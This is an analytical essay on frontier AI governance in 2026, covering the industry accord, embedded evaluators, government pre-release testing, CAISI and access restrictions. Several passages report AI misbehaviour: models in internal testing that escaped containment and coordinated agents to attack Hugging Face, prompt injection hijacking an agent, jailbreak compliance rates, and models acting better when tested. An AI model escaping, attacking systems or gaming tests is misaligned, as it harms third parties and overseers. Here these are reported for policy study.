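Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outsiders access on terms more specific than the accord's. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

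OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. These requests are weaker than a veto, but a report delayed until after a launch can't affect that launch.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for government agencies that have a legal right to be there and can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. But METR can publish its reports, while bank examiners' reports are normally secret. This gives METR some power as long as the redactions stay narrow, because a damaging public report could drive away a company's customers or bring in regulators.

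These evaluators might also satisfy the accord's third layer, which accepts an "auditor or evaluator". Desai's questions about independence apply to them too. Goodfire took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and now assesses Anthropic's main rival. This arrangement may be harmless, but the accord has no rule for deciding whether it is.

### What the companies ask of governments

OpenAI once asked for much more government control than it is under now. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licences. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. In May 2025, when a senator asked about a heavy-handed system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be disastrous.

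Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed legal duties that were mainly about disclosure. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests for each model, and lying about whether they had followed the framework would be illegal. Anthropic suggested exempting smaller firms, with cut-offs at around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. These rules would give a government better information and let it prosecute developers that lied, but they wouldn't let officials hold back a model whose developer had honestly disclosed that it was dangerous.

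A government that wanted to block such a model would need a rule for when to do it, and could adapt one from company frameworks. A regulator could hold back any model that had crossed a threshold until somebody outside the company confirmed that the matching safeguard worked. People would then argue mostly about who sets the threshold and what happens when the tests are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4. A regulator that had to prove danger would rarely block anything, while a company that had to prove safety might wait a very long time, because nobody knows how to prove that a model lacks an ability.

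Companies have an interest in how AI is regulated, though a proposal that benefits them can still be a good idea. Disclosure rules would change little for Anthropic, which already publishes most of what it asked lawmakers to require, and mandatory licensing could keep out new competitors.

### Partners as well as adversaries

The accord makes more sense if states and AI companies are not simply rivals. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) criticise research that treats the relationship between states and companies as zero-sum. They classify interactions by which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other.

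| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **The state acts** | Subsidies, priority access to chips and energy, protection from antitrust cases | Fines, export controls, compulsory safety checks, cutting off electricity |
| **A company acts** | Obeying rules, supporting oversight, supplying the armed forces | Refusing orders, threatening to move abroad, lobbying for weak rules, keeping technical details secret |

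The accord fits more than one category. The companies strengthened the state a little by accepting that it may ask them for audits and dates. They also gained from the accord, because the state's endorsement of self-regulation makes it harder for critics to say that nobody is in charge. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes the accord to mean that the United States will stick with self-regulation.

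This way of sorting helps explain why governments don't simply take the strongest powers available. A state that relies on a company for tax revenue, military software and an advantage over China would hurt itself by weakening the company. Singh and Reuel give Singapore as an example of dependence, where technology contributed 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024. A government in that position may hesitate to regulate a company that could leave.

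The boxes don't show how much power has moved, or whether a company meant to weaken the state, which Singh and Reuel admit is often unclear. A company can keep a model closed to the public and still let government testers examine it, so Singh and Reuel go too far when they say that closed models inherently prevent states from monitoring them.

### Reasons to leave the decisions with companies

A company's engineers know more about its models than anyone else. They watched the training run, can inspect the model's internals, and can reproduce a strange result within minutes. An official who took over the release decision would probably have to ask the same engineers what to do.

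Companies can also act faster than regulators. If a new trick gets past a filter, a company can change the filter that afternoon, while a regulation that described the old filter might stay in force for years. Tests also go out of date as models improve, and it's hard to write a law around a test that will be useless by next year.

Another reason to let companies decide is the fear of government abuse. Officials who control what AI may do can have it help them watch their critics. A company that sets its own terms can refuse, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance. Having several companies set their own terms also keeps one official's mistake from applying to all of them.

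This fear is a stronger reason to oppose some state powers than others. Officials who could rewrite a model's instructions or choose its customers would have dangerous power, but an inspector who checks whether a filter blocks nerve gas recipes gains hardly any power over citizens. So someone who distrusts the government could still accept compulsory safety checks, provided the inspectors could not use them to control the company's other choices.

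### Reasons to take them away

Companies know a lot about their models but do not always act on it. Basu recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More expertise would not have helped, because somebody inside the company had already seen the problem.

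Incentives are part of the explanation. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn its developer $2 billion and bring everyone else $3 billion in benefits, but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion, which exceeds the $5 billion in total benefits, so society should wait. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it can expect to gain at least $1 billion by releasing. These numbers are invented, but a company's expected loss is much smaller than society's whenever a possible disaster would cost much more than the company is worth.

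Executives care about more than money. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

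Even executives who want to slow down may not be able to do it alone, because each would worry that a rival would overtake them during the pause. Competitors who agree to delay their products could get into trouble under antitrust law. The accord helps a little, since all six signatories made the same promises and agreed to meet regularly about standards. But it has no penalties, so none can be sure that the others will keep those promises. A state could apply the rules to every company, including those that would never have signed.

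Some of the people closest to these decisions have resigned and criticized their companies. *AISN #81* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

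Two resignations are limited evidence about how most employees feel, because people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff. But some who stayed are also worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urged safety-minded staff to go. If many of them do, the accord's internal teams will have fewer people willing to tell an executive to stop.

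At the signing, Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies are far from having that confidence. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

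These polls are awkward for companies that set their own pace, but they don't show that Americans want officials to set it, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and also distrust the government that would have to slow it down.

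## Government testing before release

A government that wanted to slow AI down would first have to know what companies were building. To find out, US President Biden ordered companies to report on their largest models, while President Trump has invited them to give the government temporary access to new models before release.

### The 2023 reporting duty

Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was probably more than anyone had yet used to train a single model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and how they protected the weights, and to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

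Owners of very large computing clusters, capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, had to report each cluster's size and location. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Real clusters run well below full speed, so a month is more realistic. Officials could therefore have listed nearly everyone who could quickly train a covered model, before any of them started.

Compute is a crude measure of danger, because better training methods can make a small model more capable than an older, larger one. But a company knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use, so a rule based on compute gives the government earlier notice than one based on what a model can do, which can't be applied until there is a model to test.

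The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. Critics objected that Congress had written the act for military supplies, not for regulating software. The duty gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release. The Commerce Department began demanding reports in early 2024 and proposed in September to make them quarterly. It had not finished that rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty before anyone could tell how useful the reports would be.

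### The order of 2 June 2026

Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous for public release helped to inspire a new draft order. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The draft had proposed a 90-day review window. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

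The text in the Federal Register sets out a process that works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. White House officials and the Commerce Department advise them.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
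3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. Companies have good reason to want these conditions, since storing a model in more places creates more opportunities to steal it.

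The tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the classified threshold, even though biological weapons are a standard concern in the companies' own safety frameworks. The best models tend to be good at many things, so most models of concern may still meet the threshold.

The order does not tell officials what to do if a model does badly. It also states that nothing in the section on testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes this as a prohibition on creating such a requirement. The wording is narrower, because it denies only that this section creates a licensing power and does not affect agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days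 later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, its authority over exports, against two of Anthropic's models.

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above a published amount of training compute | Above a classified level of cyber ability |
| When the government finds out | Before and during training | When the developer comes forward, usually near release |
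| What it receives | Reports, including the company's test results | Use of the model itself |
| Compulsory | Yes | No |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. This improvement seems to have few drawbacks, although another assessor would need some of the 30 days.

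### A framework that few people have read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on 1 August. Three days later the White House reviewed it with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration had no plans to publish it.

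Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, describes a framework that covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with restricted access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is responsible.

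The framework excludes open-weight models, although pre-release testing matters more for them than for closed models because nobody can recall an open model after its release. The administration has not made its reasons public, but it may want to avoid burdening American open models while Chinese ones are popular.

Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) adds that the White House did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, and companies have since relied largely on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final text had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. The Super Intelligence Force's request for incident reports in October may partly fill that gap.

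There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Disclosing them could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to score just below the threshold. These reasons hardly apply to the rules about who takes part and how officials decide. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order classifies the testing process but not the framework. An official quoted in the article responded that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

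More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their complaint that the preview had mostly excluded smaller and open-source developers. Larger companies helped edit the draft, while a small competitor that doesn't know the rules can't plan a release around them.

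Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarianism, had already sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the framework's text, participants and legal authority, but not the classified tests. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but by the start of November the administration had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework apparently remained unpublished in early December.

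### What CAISI does

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It later made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation.

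Good testing of this kind is more like trying to break into a system than giving it an exam. In 2025 CAISI's staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. By combining them with hidden instructions that hijack the agent, an attacker could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The agreement gave CAISI no power to order a repair, but CAISI didn't need it in this case because OpenAI also wanted the flaws fixed.

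CAISI has about $15 million in 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that it is spending over two years. The AI Security Institute, its British counterpart, has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. This difference may help explain why OpenAI's published notes on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems that the companies did not publish, but the lists suggest that an American company can learn more from the British institute than from CAISI.

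The public has learned more from CAISI about Chinese models than about any other models. In 2025 NIST announced that CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test. Later that year CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

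In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's account of Wall Street Journal reporting. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked for the decision to be softened. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and discourage businesses from using unsafe Chinese models. In July, however, CAISI (2026) and the British institute published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Americans can therefore read their government's view of some Chinese models more easily than its view of the models they use at work.

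### Knowledge without authority

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before government action took it offline in June, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a contest between advisers and cabinet members. No company or agency is legally required to listen to CAISI. In April, the White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became CAISI's head.

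A tester without authority can be useful when a company wants to fix a problem, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but is much less useful when the fix is expensive. If testers decided that a model needed another three months of work, the company would lose three months of sales by following their advice, and it could safely ignore them. If it released the model anyway, officials who objected would have to find some other power to use, probably in a hurry.

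### What testing can miss

Testing can miss failures that will be common after release. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help in one out of every 1,000 attempts of a certain kind. Testers who make 3,000 independent attempts still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the public then makes a million such attempts a day, the model will give dangerous help about 1,000 times a day. Determined attackers succeed more often than one time in 1,000, because they repeat and share the methods that work.

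Testers also depend on what the company gives them. If they get the model with its safety filters on, they learn how well the filters work but may not learn what the model could do for someone who stole it and removed them. If they lack the tools the company's engineers use with the model, such as software for running many copies together, they will underestimate what it can do. The model may also behave better when it detects a test. A careful government would ask for several versions of the model and for help from the company's staff, but under a voluntary arrangement the company can refuse.

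The framework's timing creates a larger gap, because it may leave out models that companies never plan to release. The 30-day window is tied to a planned release, and according to Axios, officials on 4 August encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. That timing makes sense for consumer safety, since testers see nearly the same product that customers will get. The June order lets developers ask about models still under development, but does not require them to.

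In July, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a large website for sharing AI models. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 had joined the attack, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. A review shortly before release would have come too late, because the models were still in internal testing. OpenAI and the two evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks, which allowed everyone to learn from the incident, but only after the harm had occurred.

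Internal use is also the stage that matters most to Cotra's argument. The 2023 duty would have worked somewhat better here than a review tied to release, because it applied to training whether or not the company planned to sell the model. But officials would have learned only that a large model existed, not necessarily how the company was using it.

Sudden jumps in ability are a problem even for testers with full access. A cyberattack might need twenty steps in a row, with a single mistake ruining the attempt. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time would complete the attack about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step it would succeed 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the whole task. Testers can partly guard against this by scoring each step separately, which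 would have shown that the first model was more dangerous than its overall success rate suggested. But they can't score the steps of an attack that nobody has thought of, and a new tool or better instructions can improve a model after the review has finished.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised the June order because it still allows companies to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The basic argument for mandatory testing is that a voluntary test attracts developers that expect a good result, while those that suspect a serious problem have the most to gain by staying away. Requiring every developer to take part would also stop rivals from using those 30 days to overtake a careful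 company.

Many opponents fear that testing will in practice become licensing, which could happen without any new law. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June order voluntary in form but points to the institutions it creates, and TechTarget warns that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. Protect Democracy calls the result a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. A company has little real choice if it believes that refusing a test will bring an export order or lose it a contract.

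The voluntary system may already have some of the faults its supporters fear in a compulsory one. A statutory licence would at least come with published criteria, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. Officials making an informal request can ask for more than any law allows, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with them may never learn whether it could have refused. Favouritism is also more likely when companies can't see what their competitors have agreed to.

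Testing can be compulsory without licensing, and American merger law offers a possible model. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to stop the deal must go to court. An AI law could similarly require developers to submit a model and wait a fixed time, after which they could release it unless a judge agreed to a delay. The law could also cover models for internal use, with the waiting period starting when employees first get access. Officials can prolong merger reviews by asking for more documents, so a fixed period would need firm limits on extensions.

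Such a law would require far more testers. If five companies each submitted six models a year, CAISI would have thirty to examine, usually two or three at a time. Spending its whole 2026 budget on them would provide $500,000 a model and leave nothing for research or Chinese models. According to Transformer, one bill before the House in the summer of 2026 would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its present role into law. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but a dispute over overriding state laws had left it with little chance of passing in that Congress. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger CAISI, along with federal rules that override state rules, in a blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed.

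Opponents can reasonably reply that a legal waiting period would be easy to lengthen once it existed. The draft that Trump rejected in May proposed 90 days. Companies release new models every few weeks or months, so a delay that long could last until the next model was ready.

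## Government control over who may use a model

Officials can learn what a model can do by testing it, but someone still has to decide who may use it. Whoever makes that decision for a closed model can also demand extra safeguards, or withdraw the model after millions of people have started using it. Much of this authority seems to have moved from American companies to the White House between April and July 2026, although the White House denied having it.

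| Model | Who chose the users | Legal basis | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in contact with officials | A company's freedom to choose its customers | From 7 April, with no fixed end |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | A disputed reading of export law | 12 to 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, reportedly with official approval of each customer | None (officials made a request) | 26 June to 9 July |
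| Later frontier models | Disputed between the White House and news reports | None made public | From July, with no announced end |

### Anthropic chooses its own users

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. An attacker with the same model could have found and used the same flaws.

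Outsiders could not check most of this evidence at the time, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. Once a flaw is fixed and the document is public, anyone can confirm that the document matches the code.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of use. No law required Anthropic to limit access to the model, and the company needed no special authority to choose its customers.

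Officials had some say even at this stage. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to the Washington Post. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The company named in news reports denied having ties to China, but the affair damaged officials' trust in Anthropic's choices.

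The restrictions on Mythos loosened in stages. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for the public. In October the company replaced Glasswing with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

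Amazon's researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials. According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes the next day to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off access for everyone.

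Both sides relied on the same Amazon report. David Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Politico reporting relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. The company later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security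 executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no AI model has these, so the standard would have blocked every comparable release. Anthropic has since begun drafting a more graduated one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four questions:

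- How much more can an attacker do with it than with tools that are already widely available?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the method?

If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first question, because other models gave the same help. The scale would have been useful in June, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own scores.

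### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a company by private letter, with immediate effect. It had sent such letters fairly regularly about chips for China, according to Just Security, but this was the first time the government had used export controls on access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

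The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd and raises the more basic question of whether using Fable involves an export at all. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. In 2016 the department said that potential access alone was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

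The deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. That exemption counts against a possible government reply that people can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible. An answer containing information needed to build hacking tools might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was disputed. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

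A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The doubts about the law had made little practical difference, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter and even an urgent lawsuit takes days. Anthropic would have had to risk prosecution to keep its models running in the meantime.

### What the government got

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it removed the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong, which would make the old safeguards a weak reason for a worldwide shutdown.

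Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It agreed to report serious bypasses of those safeguards promptly and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. These promises cover more than the cyber abilities addressed in the June executive order. They are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while its best products were offline.

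### From a request to approved lists

Before the Fable dispute had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which calls this the first such request before an American model's launch. The offices cited security concerns, and Quartz (2026) reports that the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had drawn their attention.

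The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each one, while OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI examined the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, after the White House reportedly cleared the launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argues that this clearance formalised government approval of frontier releases.

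Five days later the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. Such a clearinghouse collects and verifies reports of flaws, keeps organisations from duplicating searches, and gets the most urgent repairs to the people who need them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The White House (2026) announcement does not mention choosing who may use a model.

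CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

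The denial is hard to reconcile with the Fable order, which was compulsory. It fits the GPT-5.6 case better because OpenAI could legally have refused, although it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models for refusing. The two accounts may also describe the same practice, since under the June order developers and the government choose early users together.

It is unclear what happened to this arrangement. In August, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was uncertain which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether foreign governments could qualify. Anthropic's October notice invites security teams to apply to its own programme and does not mention government approval, but a private understanding with the government would not appear in such a notice.

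### Why cloud providers matter

Amazon had several roles in the Fable affair. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. It also sold access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected customers from the first day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

A cloud provider that sells access to a model can help a government in several ways. Its engineers may be able to test the model at least as thoroughly as officials can. Its customers' billing details could help enforce a list of approved users, and it can shut down its own machines in an emergency. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models, so officials who wanted to control access to a closed model would have to deal with only a few firms.

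The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers could become "quasi-regulators", sharing control over releases with AI companies and the government. They would have large conflicts of interest. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic failed, but it also develops competing models. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models, yet only Anthropic received an order. Amazon would not discuss the calls and said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. A formal reporting channel that was open to any tester and let the developer respond would depend less on which executive was speaking to the White House at the time.

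The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials can count machines but not copies of software. But a closed model runs in a data centre, which is a physical chokepoint, and this is why Fable could become unavailable in an evening. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models.

### How long a gate can hold

Once an open-weight model can do what a restricted model does, anyone with enough computers can get the same ability despite the restriction. This kind of control can therefore last only as long as open models lag behind closed ones.

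In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch's figure is more relevant to an access restriction meant to prevent hacking. Counted from the Mythos announcement, that period would have ended between early October and early November.

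These are averages over past models, and the next gap could be shorter or longer. A withheld model may be ahead of everything on sale, in which case competitors would need longer to match it than Raschka's figure implies. Withholding it may also slow down developers who train on stronger models' answers. But theft of the weights would end the delay immediately, and a foreign government might secretly have a comparable model.

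By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them. The table shows how many of 10,000 flaws would remain at three hypothetical repair rates if nobody found any more.

| Repairs a week | Left after three months | Left after six months |
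|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6,750 | 3,500 |
| 500 | 3,500 | None |
| 1,000 | None | None |

At 500 repairs a week, defenders have enough time under Epoch's figure for the gap but not under Raschka's. Spending on repairs can therefore matter as much as extra weeks of secrecy.

A repair also protects nobody until people install it. A large bank might install it within days, but an old hospital scanner might never get it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need advanced cyber tools, but by June it had given access to only about 200. The next model may find flaws that Mythos missed, and those would need repairs too.

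A delay helps most when defenders can use the restricted model to remove the danger, as they often can with software. If a model made it easier to produce a biological weapon, a six-month delay might be enough to improve the screening of DNA orders, but it would not make people immune, so restricting access would mostly postpone the danger.

The 18-day restriction on Fable 5 did little to help defenders. It gave Anthropic time to improve a filter, but it also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to protect software. Those people could have continued their work with Anthropic's other models, which stayed available.

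### The case for gating and the objections

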